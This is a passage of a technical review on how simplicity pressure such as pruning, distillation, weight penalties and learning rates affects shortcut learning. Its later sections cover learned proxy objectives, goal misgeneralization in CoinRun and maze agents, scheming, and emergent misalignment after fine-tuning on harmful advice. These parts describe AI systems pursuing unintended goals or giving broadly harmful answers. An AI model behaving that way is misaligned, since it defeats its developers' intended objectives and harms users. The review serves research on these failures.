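| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | Rise |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | Fall |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | Rise |
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | Fall |

All four error rates rose, including the two that a stronger gender shortcut should have lowered. The largest increase in percentage points was among blond women, for whom the shortcut gives the right answer. Pruning seems to have made the model worse at recognizing blond hair in general, and blond is a minority label in both sexes.

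Later work also links the damage from pruning to rarity. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested two network architectures and four pruning methods on medical images, and found that common classes withstood pruning better than rare ones. Small differences between classes need a control, though, because fine-tuning alone can also change their accuracy. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, fine-tuning without pruning shifted the accuracy of individual classes by a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and pruning 70 percent of the weights shifted it by a further 5.7. Pruning accounted for most of the class differences only when it removed 90 percent of the weights. The study also found that deleting weights doesn't necessarily simplify what a network computes.

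### Small students and large teachers

A distilled student differs from its teacher in both size and training, so isolating the effect of distillation requires a comparison with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Du and colleagues compared four language models with 66 million weights each, about 60 percent of BERT's size. Two distilled models scored 51.2 and 51.4 percent on HANS. A model made from BERT's first six layers scored 51.6 percent, and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch scored 52.2 percent. The paper attributes part of the distilled models' weakness to distillation, but the four scores differ by at most 1 point, while all are about 8 points below BERT's.

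In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) made the same comparison with language and image networks of several sizes. They tested ordinary training and eight methods for reducing shortcut use, including a form of the margin control that Puli and colleagues proposed. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shortcut-breaking tests was generally larger for students than for their teachers. A stronger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

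However, distilled students did better on ordinary tests than same-size students trained without a teacher, and about equally well on tests where the shortcut fails. The wider gap between the two kinds of test therefore came from higher accuracy on ordinary tests.

Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, planted a shortcut in data used to identify web services from encrypted internet traffic. The teacher was a group of five networks with 11.3 million weights in total, and each student had about 101,000. When the shortcut was not perfectly reliable, students relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did, whether or not they had learned from a teacher. However, a teacher that used the shortcut made its student overconfident, even though the student never saw the planted feature.

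These results suggest that network size is the cause. The effect is the opposite of the one Sagawa and colleagues found, where larger reweighted networks did worse on the worst group. A very small network may be unable to represent the core feature, while a very large one can memorize the exceptions. Abbasi's student networks had 101,000 weights, far too few to memorize the more than one million examples they trained on at a time.

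*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) trains students to resemble the finished teacher but not an early version of it, on the assumption that the early version relies on shortcuts. The method outperformed standard distillation for 12 of 13 teacher-student pairs, but according to the paper, severely compressed students may still need low-level shortcuts to tell classes apart.

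### Large learning rates

A network can be easy to prune without having been pruned. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that training with a large learning rate (step size) can produce networks that resist shortcuts and also keep much of their accuracy when neurons or filters are later removed.

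They used several image datasets with planted shortcuts. In their Colored MNIST, the digit always determines the label, and colour disagrees with the label in 2.5 percent of the training images. MNIST-CIFAR combines a digit, which is the shortcut, with a photograph, as Shah and colleagues' images did. Double MNIST shows two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut. The test images break the link between shortcut and label.

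The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy of ResNet18 as one setting varied. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than their squares. Momentum adds part of each training step to the next.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% | 88.1–96.4% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% | 86.8–97.1% |
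| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% | 87.6–95.9% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% | 85.6–95.7% |
| L2 penalty at a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 46.9–48.3% | 96.7–97.8% |

The best L2 setting came within 3 points of the best learning rate on every dataset and beat it on Double MNIST. Combining the two worked best. The ranges show that a weight penalty of some strength can accompany much less shortcut use under ordinary training, but they don't show whether accuracy rose steadily with λ.

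On Waterbirds, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues found that a heavy penalty sharply lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training. But they also used a much smaller learning rate with that penalty, and the penalized network failed to fit most of the training images in the rarest group, whereas Barsbey and colleagues normally trained until the network classified every training image correctly.

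Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large steps to confident errors. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, so it gets typical examples right and exceptions wrong. Large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly, which makes it very confident in both cases. Under the logistic loss, the exceptions then have most of the influence on the next steps.

The gradient factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) from the account of gradient starvation shows the size of this effect. Suppose exceptions make up 2.5 percent of the data, and the margins are 1 on typical examples and −1 on exceptions. The exceptions then supply 6.5 percent of the total factor, but 79 percent if the outputs become five times as large. A network with a small learning rate spends longer at modest margins, so it has time to memorize the exceptions while keeping the shortcut.

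Across their runs, test accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. In an experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a high learning rate gave nearly all its benefit within the first 1,000 steps, which also suggests that the early phase matters. But this explanation can't account for all the results in the table. A weight penalty limits how much the outputs grow, so it should weaken the effect, yet it raised accuracy almost as much as the high learning rate did.

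The benefit also varied with the network. On MNIST-CIFAR, a fully connected network's accuracy stayed between 35.2 and 35.4 percent as the learning rate changed. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9 to 48.2 percent, far below the almost 90 percent that group DRO reached with ResNet-50.

### A penalty on outputs

Spectral decoupling, the remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed for gradient starvation, penalizes the squared outputs of the network instead of its squared weights. For labels of +1 and −1, the squared output equals the squared margin, so the loss for an example with margin m is

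$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2.$$

Without the second term, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With it, each example has a best margin m*, at which

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m^*}}=\lambda m^*.$$

For λ = 0.1, the best margin is about 1.6. A shortcut that pushes typical examples beyond this point now raises their loss.

The earlier four-point task shows how an output penalty differs from weight decay. Suppose the shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 percent of the time. With weight a on the core feature and b on the shortcut, typical examples have a margin of a + b and exceptions have a margin of a − b. Both can equal m* only if b is zero, so the best solution has b = 0 at every strength of the output penalty. As weight decay gets stronger, b approaches 0.9a.

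Unpenalized training also eventually eliminates reliance on the shortcut, but very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's weight is still about a quarter of the core feature's after 10,000 steps and a seventh after a million. With an output penalty of λ = 0.1, once training is close to the optimum, the shortcut's weight shrinks by about two-thirds every 420 steps.

The example also shows that the method fails when the shortcut matches every label. Every example is then typical, and any weights with a + b = m* are optimal. Once the shortcut has brought the margins to m*, no gradient remains for the core feature. An output penalty can help with such a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength varies between examples, because the core feature is then needed to even out the margins.

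Spectral decoupling keeps outputs small, so it also works against the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues describe, which depends on large outputs. Yet both the output penalty and large outputs can raise the relative influence of exceptions. The penalty cancels the gradient from typical examples once their margins are large enough, while large outputs make that gradient fade.

### Equal margins

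Margin control, proposed by Puli and colleagues, uses losses that directly favour similar margins on all examples. Ordinary losses reward margins above the required size, or at least do not penalize them. The squared loss (1 − m)², for example, penalizes a margin of 3 as much as a margin of −1.

Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples, shows why uniform margins could help. If every margin only has to be at least 1, many sets of weights work, including ones that use the shortcut for most examples and random inputs for the exceptions. Requiring every margin to equal 1 instead gives 1,000 equations that the 300 weights must satisfy. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on everything else satisfies them all, and with random inputs it is almost certainly the only solution.

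This argument no longer holds when there are more inputs than examples. The model can then use the shortcut and correct each example's margin separately with the random inputs, so that all the margins are equal.

The core feature must also be equally strong in all examples. In the earlier calculation with core values of 0.5 and 2, the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut and has a margin of exactly 1 on both kinds of example, so requiring equal margins would not remove the shortcut.

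Puli and colleagues also suggested that large learning rates help because they make margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by dividing the average loss on typical examples by the average loss on exceptions, a ratio that would be 1 if the losses were equal. The ratio fell from 0.0039 with a small learning rate to 0.0034 with a large one on Colored MNIST, and from 0.0095 to 0.0000074 on Double MNIST. The losses were therefore less equal with the large learning rate, even though those networks relied less on the shortcut. This counts against margin equality as the explanation for why large learning rates help, but not against margin control itself.

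### A penalty on sensitivity to chosen features

A penalty can also target the features that look like shortcuts. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) describes a method called SITAR, which first trains a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, each of which tends to control a separate property of the image. SITAR then measures v_j, the absolute correlation between each number z_j and the label. While training the classifier, it adds random noise to each z_j in proportion to v_j and penalizes any resulting change in the classifier's output.

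For small amounts of noise, Pal and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to adding

$$\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\rVert^2$$

to the loss, apart from a weighting of the outputs and a term for curvature. Here α sets the strength of the noise, and the derivative measures how strongly the classifier's output f responds to z_j. On Colored MNIST, the number that controlled colour had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. A number that controlled shape and had a correlation of 0.1 would get a penalty about 52 times smaller for the same sensitivity, so the classifier has a strong incentive to use shape.

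When colour matched the label in 90 percent of the training images, ordinary training scored 27.3 percent on images with the relationship reversed, and SITAR scored 71.5 percent. When colour matched every training label, ordinary training scored 0.0 percent and SITAR scored 70.3 percent, close to the 75 percent limit for a model that uses only the digit. When colour carried no information, SITAR scored 4 points lower than ordinary training.

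In a separate experiment, increasing α from zero raised accuracy on the reversed images from about 10 percent to between 65 and 70 percent. Adding the same amount of noise to every number didn't help, and neither did targeted noise when the network mixed colour and shape in the same numbers. The benefit therefore depended on which sensitivities the method penalized.

If the training data contain no exceptions, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which feature is the shortcut. SITAR therefore assumes that the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label than any single number describing the core feature. The label flips in Colored MNIST help make this assumption true. If one number captured the core feature well, SITAR would penalize that number most.

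The results on photographs are mixed. On Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training data, SITAR working from the pixels raised worst-group accuracy only from 23.9 to 31.0 percent. With a pretrained network and the standard training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6 to 87.3 percent. On tissue images from hospitals absent from training, accuracy rose from 81.6 to 83.3 percent, but the runs varied by about 2 points.

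### Penalties that suppress valid features

A penalty that can't tell shortcuts from valid features will weaken both. Hong and colleagues derive this for linear models with an L2 penalty that exempts the features known to be valid. The penalty multiplies the weight along each remaining direction by

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

where s is the variance in that direction that the known features don't explain. At λ = 0.1, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 91 percent of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps half. If the shortcut varies a great deal and an unrecognized valid feature varies little, the valid feature loses more.

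They also give conditions under which different penalties remove a shortcut completely. In their simplest case, the label depends on a known feature C and an unrecognized valid feature U, both with positive weights. In the training data, the shortcut is an exact combination of the two:

$$S=\delta_cC+\delta_uU.$$

If δ_c is positive, an L1 penalty leaves the shortcut unused when δ_c + δ_u is at most 1. Adding one unit of weight to S replaces δ_c units on C and δ_u units on U, so it lowers the penalty only if δ_c + δ_u is more than 1. Their condition for leaving the shortcut unused under an L2 penalty can't hold if both coefficients are positive, because spreading weight over correlated features always reduces the sum of squares.

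An L1 penalty can fail even after every variable is rescaled to a variance of 1. Hong and colleagues argue that it succeeds because the rescaling makes δ_c + δ_u equal to 1, but the sum can be larger. For example, if C and U are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then S = 0.6C + 0.8U also has variance 1, but its coefficients add up to 1.4. If the label is also 0.6C + 0.8U, a single weight of 1 on the shortcut S replaces two weights that add up to 1.4, so the L1 penalty favours the shortcut.

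The condition also assumes a penalty on all three weights, but the penalty in their experiments exempts C. With that exemption, the same reasoning requires only that δ_u be at most 1, and the model in this example would not use the shortcut. Whether the penalty works can therefore depend on knowing some of the valid features in advance.

The most successful method in their synthetic tests gives each feature its own penalty, equal to one divided by its estimated causal effect on the label, so a feature with almost no effect gets a very large penalty. However, the researchers set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which made the shortcut's penalty a thousand times as large as each of the others. This shows that a targeted penalty works when the shortcut is already known.

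Correlations alone are an unreliable way to decide which features to penalize. Hong and colleagues classed variables in the hospital records as known valid features if their correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, whereas SITAR treats a strong correlation with the label as the sign of a shortcut.

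## Whether simplicity pressure selects a simpler proxy objective

The penalties in the preceding experiments changed which features a network used to predict a label. Some researchers worry that similar pressure could also affect what a trained agent pursues. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) state this concern most fully in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

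"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that also runs a search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the objective used in training, but the mesa-optimizer's own objective is whichever one happened to produce good scores in training.

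In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent earns the same reward there whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two objectives would lead it to different places.

Hubinger and colleagues make the case against simplicity pressure in several parts of the paper. Put together, it has four premises:

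1. Training can produce a system that pursues an objective of its own.
2. Several objectives fit the training data equally well.
3. Pressure toward short descriptions favours objectives that are short to state or easy to read off the input.
4. The intended objective is usually not the shortest of those that fit.

They also see an advantage in such pressure. A policy that uses the general structure of the task has a shorter description than one that memorizes the right output for each situation, and it also works in new situations. For one long, complicated maze, for example, a list of every turn may take more bits than a program that can solve any maze. Strong enough pressure could therefore produce the general program from a single maze.

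But the general program is itself a mesa-optimizer. On their account, a penalty on description length makes a network more likely to have an objective of its own, and makes that objective more likely to be a simple proxy. They apply the phrase "double-edged sword" only to a penalty on computing time, which discourages internal search but favours proxies if search arises anyway, because an agent with a good proxy doesn't have to work out at each step what would serve the real objective.

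### Whether there is an objective to select

Hubinger and colleagues support the idea that training produces optimizers with a toy model. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a total effort P to spend, measured in bits. It can spend f(x) of this on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of optimization in whatever situation the agent meets, and divide the rest among the N policies. Each situation then gets

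$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

In this model, total optimization power is largest where f′(x) = 1/N, where f(x) is the search power gained from x bits of training effort and N is the number of kinds of situation. With 1,000 kinds of situation, it is worth spending up to 1,000 bits of training effort on each additional bit of search. Diverse environments therefore favour search, although the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but they did not know whether later systems would.

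Behaviour alone can't show whether a network has an internal objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. An agent that always runs to the right may be planning a route to the right-hand end, or it may only have a rule to press the "right" button in response to most images. In the second case, saying that its objective is to reach the right-hand end only summarizes its behaviour.

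A weaker version of the argument does not require internal search. Simplicity pressure could still favour the simplest policy that earns the reward, and that policy could look as if it were pursuing a proxy. This version is easier to test, and the experiments below address only this version.

If a network has an internal objective, a penalty on its weights also applies to everything else it has learned, including how to recognize objects and predict the results of its actions. The objective may account for only a small part of the total penalty, so strengthening the penalty could damage the network's perception or planning long before it replaced one objective with another.

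### From features to goals

Evidence that classifiers are biased toward simple features supports the argument only if the same bias applies to goals. It might not, for at least two reasons.

The complexity of a feature is a poor guide to the complexity of a goal that uses it, because an agent can represent a feature well without pursuing it. Kirichenko and colleagues' image networks similarly encoded the bird but relied on the background. An agent might recognize coins but give them no value. Making it pursue them might then require only a small change to the network, even if recognizing coins is complicated.

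Agents also produce much of their own training data, so exceptions to a proxy may correct an agent less than exceptions to a shortcut correct a classifier. A classifier that mislabels a photograph of a waterbird on land gets the correct label during training. An agent that runs past a coin gets no reward, but it has to touch the coin by accident before training can reinforce going there.

The comparison can also fail in the other direction. Networks memorized the exceptions in Waterbirds, but this is hard for an agent to do in a game that generates new levels, so the few exceptions it learns from may have more effect on its general behaviour.

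### Counting the objectives that fit

Hubinger and colleagues argue that there are many more proxies than correct objectives, so there are more chances for a proxy to be particularly simple. Suppose that m proxies fit the data as well as the intended objective, and that all m + 1 description lengths are drawn at random from the same distribution. The intended objective then has the shortest description with probability 1/(m + 1), or 1 percent if there are 99 proxies.

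Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against reasoning of this type in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They respond to an argument that Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Scheming AIs* (2023). That argument starts from the observation that systems that deceive their trainers could have many different goals. A similar difficulty arises for arguments that count possible proxies. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data of the same kind. We can infer little about what training selects from a count unless we also know how likely each candidate is.

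Hubinger and colleagues could reply that their argument doesn't treat all objectives as equally likely. It requires only one proxy shorter than the intended objective, and a large number of candidates is just a reason to expect that such a proxy exists.

This reply makes most of the candidates irrelevant, though. "Reach a door in the first million mazes and a window after that" fits the training data as well as "reach a door", but it takes longer to state. There are endless variations of this kind, and a learner that chooses the shortest objective would choose none of them. The number of proxies that fit therefore matters much less than whether the task allows a shorter one, as the red doors do.

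If two objectives agree on every training episode, any simplicity pressure, however weak, selects the one with the shorter description, as in the equal-fit case of two-part coding. This is a reason to expect simple proxies from any learner with a simplicity bias, but it doesn't imply that stronger weight decay would produce more of them. Stronger weight decay could do so only if some episodes distinguish the objectives, or if training would otherwise have settled on an objective that wasn't the shortest.

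### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. A translator lets any program in one general-purpose programming language run in another, so the choice of language changes description lengths by at most the length of the translator. But if the translator takes 1,000 bits and the descriptions of two objectives differ by only 50 bits, which one is shorter may depend on the language.

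Hubinger and colleagues argue that a correct objective needs an especially long description when the input contains little information about how to achieve it. Their example is human evolution. Natural selection favours the spread of genes, but early humans could not observe DNA. To care about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn description of what genes are and how human actions affect them. Caring about food and pain required much less description because humans could already sense both.

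Language models differ because their pretraining text often discusses what people want and why. Suppose a model would need 10,000 bits to build the concept of what a user intends. After pretraining, it may already have that concept among a million others, and 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million. Pretraining could then remove nearly all of the intended objective's disadvantage, just as it can reduce the additional bits needed to use a complex feature.

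Pretraining could also make proxy objectives simple to specify. "What the user intends" and "what the user will rate highly" are both familiar ideas, and either might take about 20 bits to specify. If users' ratings differ from their intentions in some training episodes, a model with the second objective would get a higher reward, and no simplicity penalty would correct that. Pretraining therefore weakens the case for expecting a proxy, but it doesn't show that the intended objective is simpler.

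In some cases, simplicity could favour the intended objective. If the training set is varied, a proxy may need special conditions to earn as much reward as the intended objective, and these could make it longer to describe. Carlsmith's report also cites a suggestion by Hubinger et al. (2023) that models trained only to predict might avoid scheming because prediction is a simple goal.

Weight decay uses yet another measure of simplicity, the size of the weights needed to connect an existing concept to the agent's actions. A concept that the network represents strongly could need only small weights even if it is complicated to define, so nobody can tell from the wording of two objectives which one weight decay would favour.

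### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the agent starts at the far left of each level and the coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. Reaching the coin is therefore the same as reaching the end of the level, even in levels the agent has never seen.

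Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin in the same places, which an agent can hit only by accident, so they did not ignore it completely.

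Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

Agents could therefore learn the coin as a goal without much difficulty, but they had no need to when it was always at the end of the level. A few counterexamples had more effect here than the exceptions in Waterbirds usually do, perhaps because the counterexamples were harder to memorize.

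A proxy was more persistent in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner. Agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large, although going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. This is better evidence of a preference for the proxy than the standard CoinRun test, in which both goals earn the same reward.

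Moving right doesn't require recognizing a coin, so it is simple by almost any measure. But Langosco and colleagues suggest another possible reason why agents learn proxies: a proxy can provide more frequent signs of progress. In one of their games, agents collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. A key isn't obviously simpler than a chest, but collecting keys gives the agent more frequent success. The same could be true of moving right in CoinRun.

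It is also hard to say which proxy the CoinRun agents had learned. The training method, PPO, uses a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. But the policy kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where the agent reached it.

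The policy therefore followed a different proxy from the critic that helped train it. An argument about the shortest objective rests on the assumption that the agent has a single objective, and even these small agents don't fit that assumption well. Langosco and colleagues also state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Colour, shape and the channels of an image

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Image networks often rely more on colour than on shape, and the agent's goal seems to reflect the same bias.

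In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more specific explanation. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After correcting this and simplifying the maze, they trained more than 1,000 agents, including groups of 100 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

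Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channels. An agent that finds its goal in the green channel can easily see the yellow gem but not the red line. It can see both the gem and a green line, so its choice between them may depend on the line's shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour came mainly from the agents' arbitrary choice of channel. An agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

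This finding doesn't rule out a simplicity bias, because "bright in the green channel" may well be simpler for a network than a diagonal shape. Most people wouldn't have called it the simple goal, though, since English has a single word for "yellow" and needs a phrase for "present in the green channel". For the agent, yellow is a combination of two channels. The red and green channels are about equally simple in principle, so simplicity can't explain why agents with different seeds relied on different channels.

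Some agents behaved in ways a typical run would not have revealed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but still navigated competently.

The order of preference can also reverse. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of various colours and shapes in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In the runs without other objects in the maze, agents generally followed shape more than colour. Their choices were consistent enough that, after scoring each object based on some of an agent's choices, Brown and Young could predict which object it would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs.

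They explain these preferences with a model that has a few hidden variables in place of the millions of weights in the network. If the variables start at zero and training uses a single goal with features φ_g, the value of another object with features φ′ becomes approximately

$$V(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix S describes how easily the agent learns to value each feature, and 1/τ is the value that training gives to the goal. Suppose S gives shape a strength of 2 and colour a strength of 1, with no confusion between features. After training on a red cross, the agent gives a blue cross 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring 1/5, so it prefers the blue cross.

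This solution is also the smallest change in the hidden variables that gives the goal its required value. It favours the more salient feature for the same reason that an L2 penalty favours large inputs in linear regression, so the model is useful for thinking about simplicity pressure. Brown and Young did not study a penalty, but in their model an L2 penalty on the hidden variables would shrink the values of the blue cross and the red ring by the same factor. The agent's preference would therefore weaken, but the order would stay the same.

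A penalty could matter more when training has several stages. Brown and Young found that goals from an earlier stage often kept some value later. In their model, with all features equally salient, training first on a red cross and then on a red ring leaves the red cross with 1.25 times the value of the red ring. The shared colour already supplied half of the red ring's value when the second stage began, so that stage taught the agent less about the ring's shape.

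With an L2 penalty during the second stage, the value of the cross shape would fade, since the new task doesn't need it. Given enough time, the red cross would end up with half the value of the red ring. The penalty would help if the second stage taught the intended goal and do harm if the first stage did. It is an open question whether a penalty on a real network's weights would act this way. Brown and Young's data also come from one architecture, with a single random seed for each agent, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that seeds can matter a lot.

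### The corner before the cheese

The clearest sign of a trade-off between simplicity and reward comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent to reach cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

In the first phase, the agent moved up and left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. In the second, it reliably headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third and last phase, it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply while the complexity of its policy rose.

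Elliott and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient. Roughly speaking, the coefficient is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs regret against this complexity. With n training episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG+\kappa\log n,$$

where G is the average regret and κ the learning coefficient, leaving out smaller terms. The learner should change from a simple policy to a complex one when

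$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\kappa_{\mathrm{complex}}-\kappa_{\mathrm{simple}}}{G_{\mathrm{simple}}-G_{\mathrm{complex}}}.$$

For example, if the coefficients are 10 and 40 and the regrets are 0.10 and 0.01, the change happens after about 2,600 episodes. If the proxy fails so rarely that the difference in regret is a tenth as large, the change happens after about 35,000 episodes. If the proxy never fails, the regrets are equal and the change never happens.

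The order of the phases also fits a conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues that systems would first become good at pursuing proxies and might later learn the intended objective. They reasoned that understanding how proxies contribute to that objective is useful only once a system can pursue the proxies.

Here a simplicity bias affects something that looks like a goal, and enough contrary experience overcomes the bias. But the bias comes from training itself. The theory describes an idealized form of Bayesian learning, which Elliott and colleagues propose as a partial model of gradient training, and it doesn't establish that a larger weight penalty would have kept the agent in the corner for longer.

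### When the simpler solution is the broader one

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. A language model fine-tuned on insecure computer code or harmful medical advice can also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations to study it.

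At least two rules fit a dataset of bad medical advice. A model could give harmful advice only on medical questions, or it could give harmful advice in general. Since every question in the dataset is medical, the rules fit equally well, but the narrow rule needs an extra condition.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared such narrow and general solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison showed the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. If the general solution also fits the data with a smaller change to the weights, a penalty on that change should favour it further.

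Simplicity would then make the behaviour spread, whereas a shortcut in an image classifier usually stops a correct response from carrying over. By the same reasoning, good behaviour learned through narrow training could also spread. Whether simplicity pressure does harm would therefore depend on the behaviour in the training data. A designer who wanted a behaviour in only one domain would have to provide examples from outside it.

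To look for alternative solutions, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice while lowering, restarting or cycling the learning rate. They searched for runs that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but gave better answers to general questions. Any such advantage became small as they evaluated more answers. Usually, a better fit to the bad advice came with more harm elsewhere. This result is consistent with training favouring a general solution, but they did not vary the strength of a penalty, and they tried only a few learning-rate schedules.

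Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival explanation. They took 822 test prompts that all allowed a harmful answer, measured how far each lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity, and scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmfulness fell with distance, with an average correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The −0.73 figure uses the best layer in each model, which makes the correlation look stronger, although the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

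Fine-tuning seems to spread bad behaviour more to prompts that resemble the training prompts than to those that don't. Li and colleagues found no such trend when they instead used instructions to make a model play an evil character. If the fine-tuned model had simply adopted the rule "give harmful advice", it should have applied that rule to dissimilar prompts too.

Changing the format of the data while keeping the content lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average, and advice generally produced more misalignment than code. Li and colleagues also compared the directions in a model's internal activity that separate its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. For one model, the directions after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice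 and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or almost none. There may be no single general solution that all these datasets favour.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about how lasting these changes are. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but response length in the data largely explained this. With lengths equalized, models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

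For datasets written as advice, there is fairly good evidence that a broad solution can be easier than a narrow one. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that simplicity determines how far the behaviour spreads. A short general rule should not depend so heavily on the format of the training data, unless the format is part of what makes a rule simple for the model.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

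A brief literature search found no direct test of the claim that stronger simplicity pressure selects a simpler proxy objective. Such a test would vary weight decay, pruning or a description-length cost and then measure which goal an agent had learned. The claim rests instead on results about features in classifiers and on experiments in which researchers trained agents without varying the pressure.

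The closest comparison is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which changes the training objective from maximizing average reward to minimizing the largest expected regret in any environment. The paper proves that an agent can learn a proxy goal when it approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In gridworld experiments, standard training on random levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always find the solution the theory describes.

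As with ordinary training and group DRO, the effect of a penalty could depend on whether training uses average reward or a worst-case objective. If 2 percent of CoinRun levels have a misplaced coin, ignoring the coin lowers average reward by only a fiftieth as much as it lowers reward on those levels. The penalty would therefore have to be 50 times as strong under the worst-case objective to favor a simpler policy that ignores the coin.

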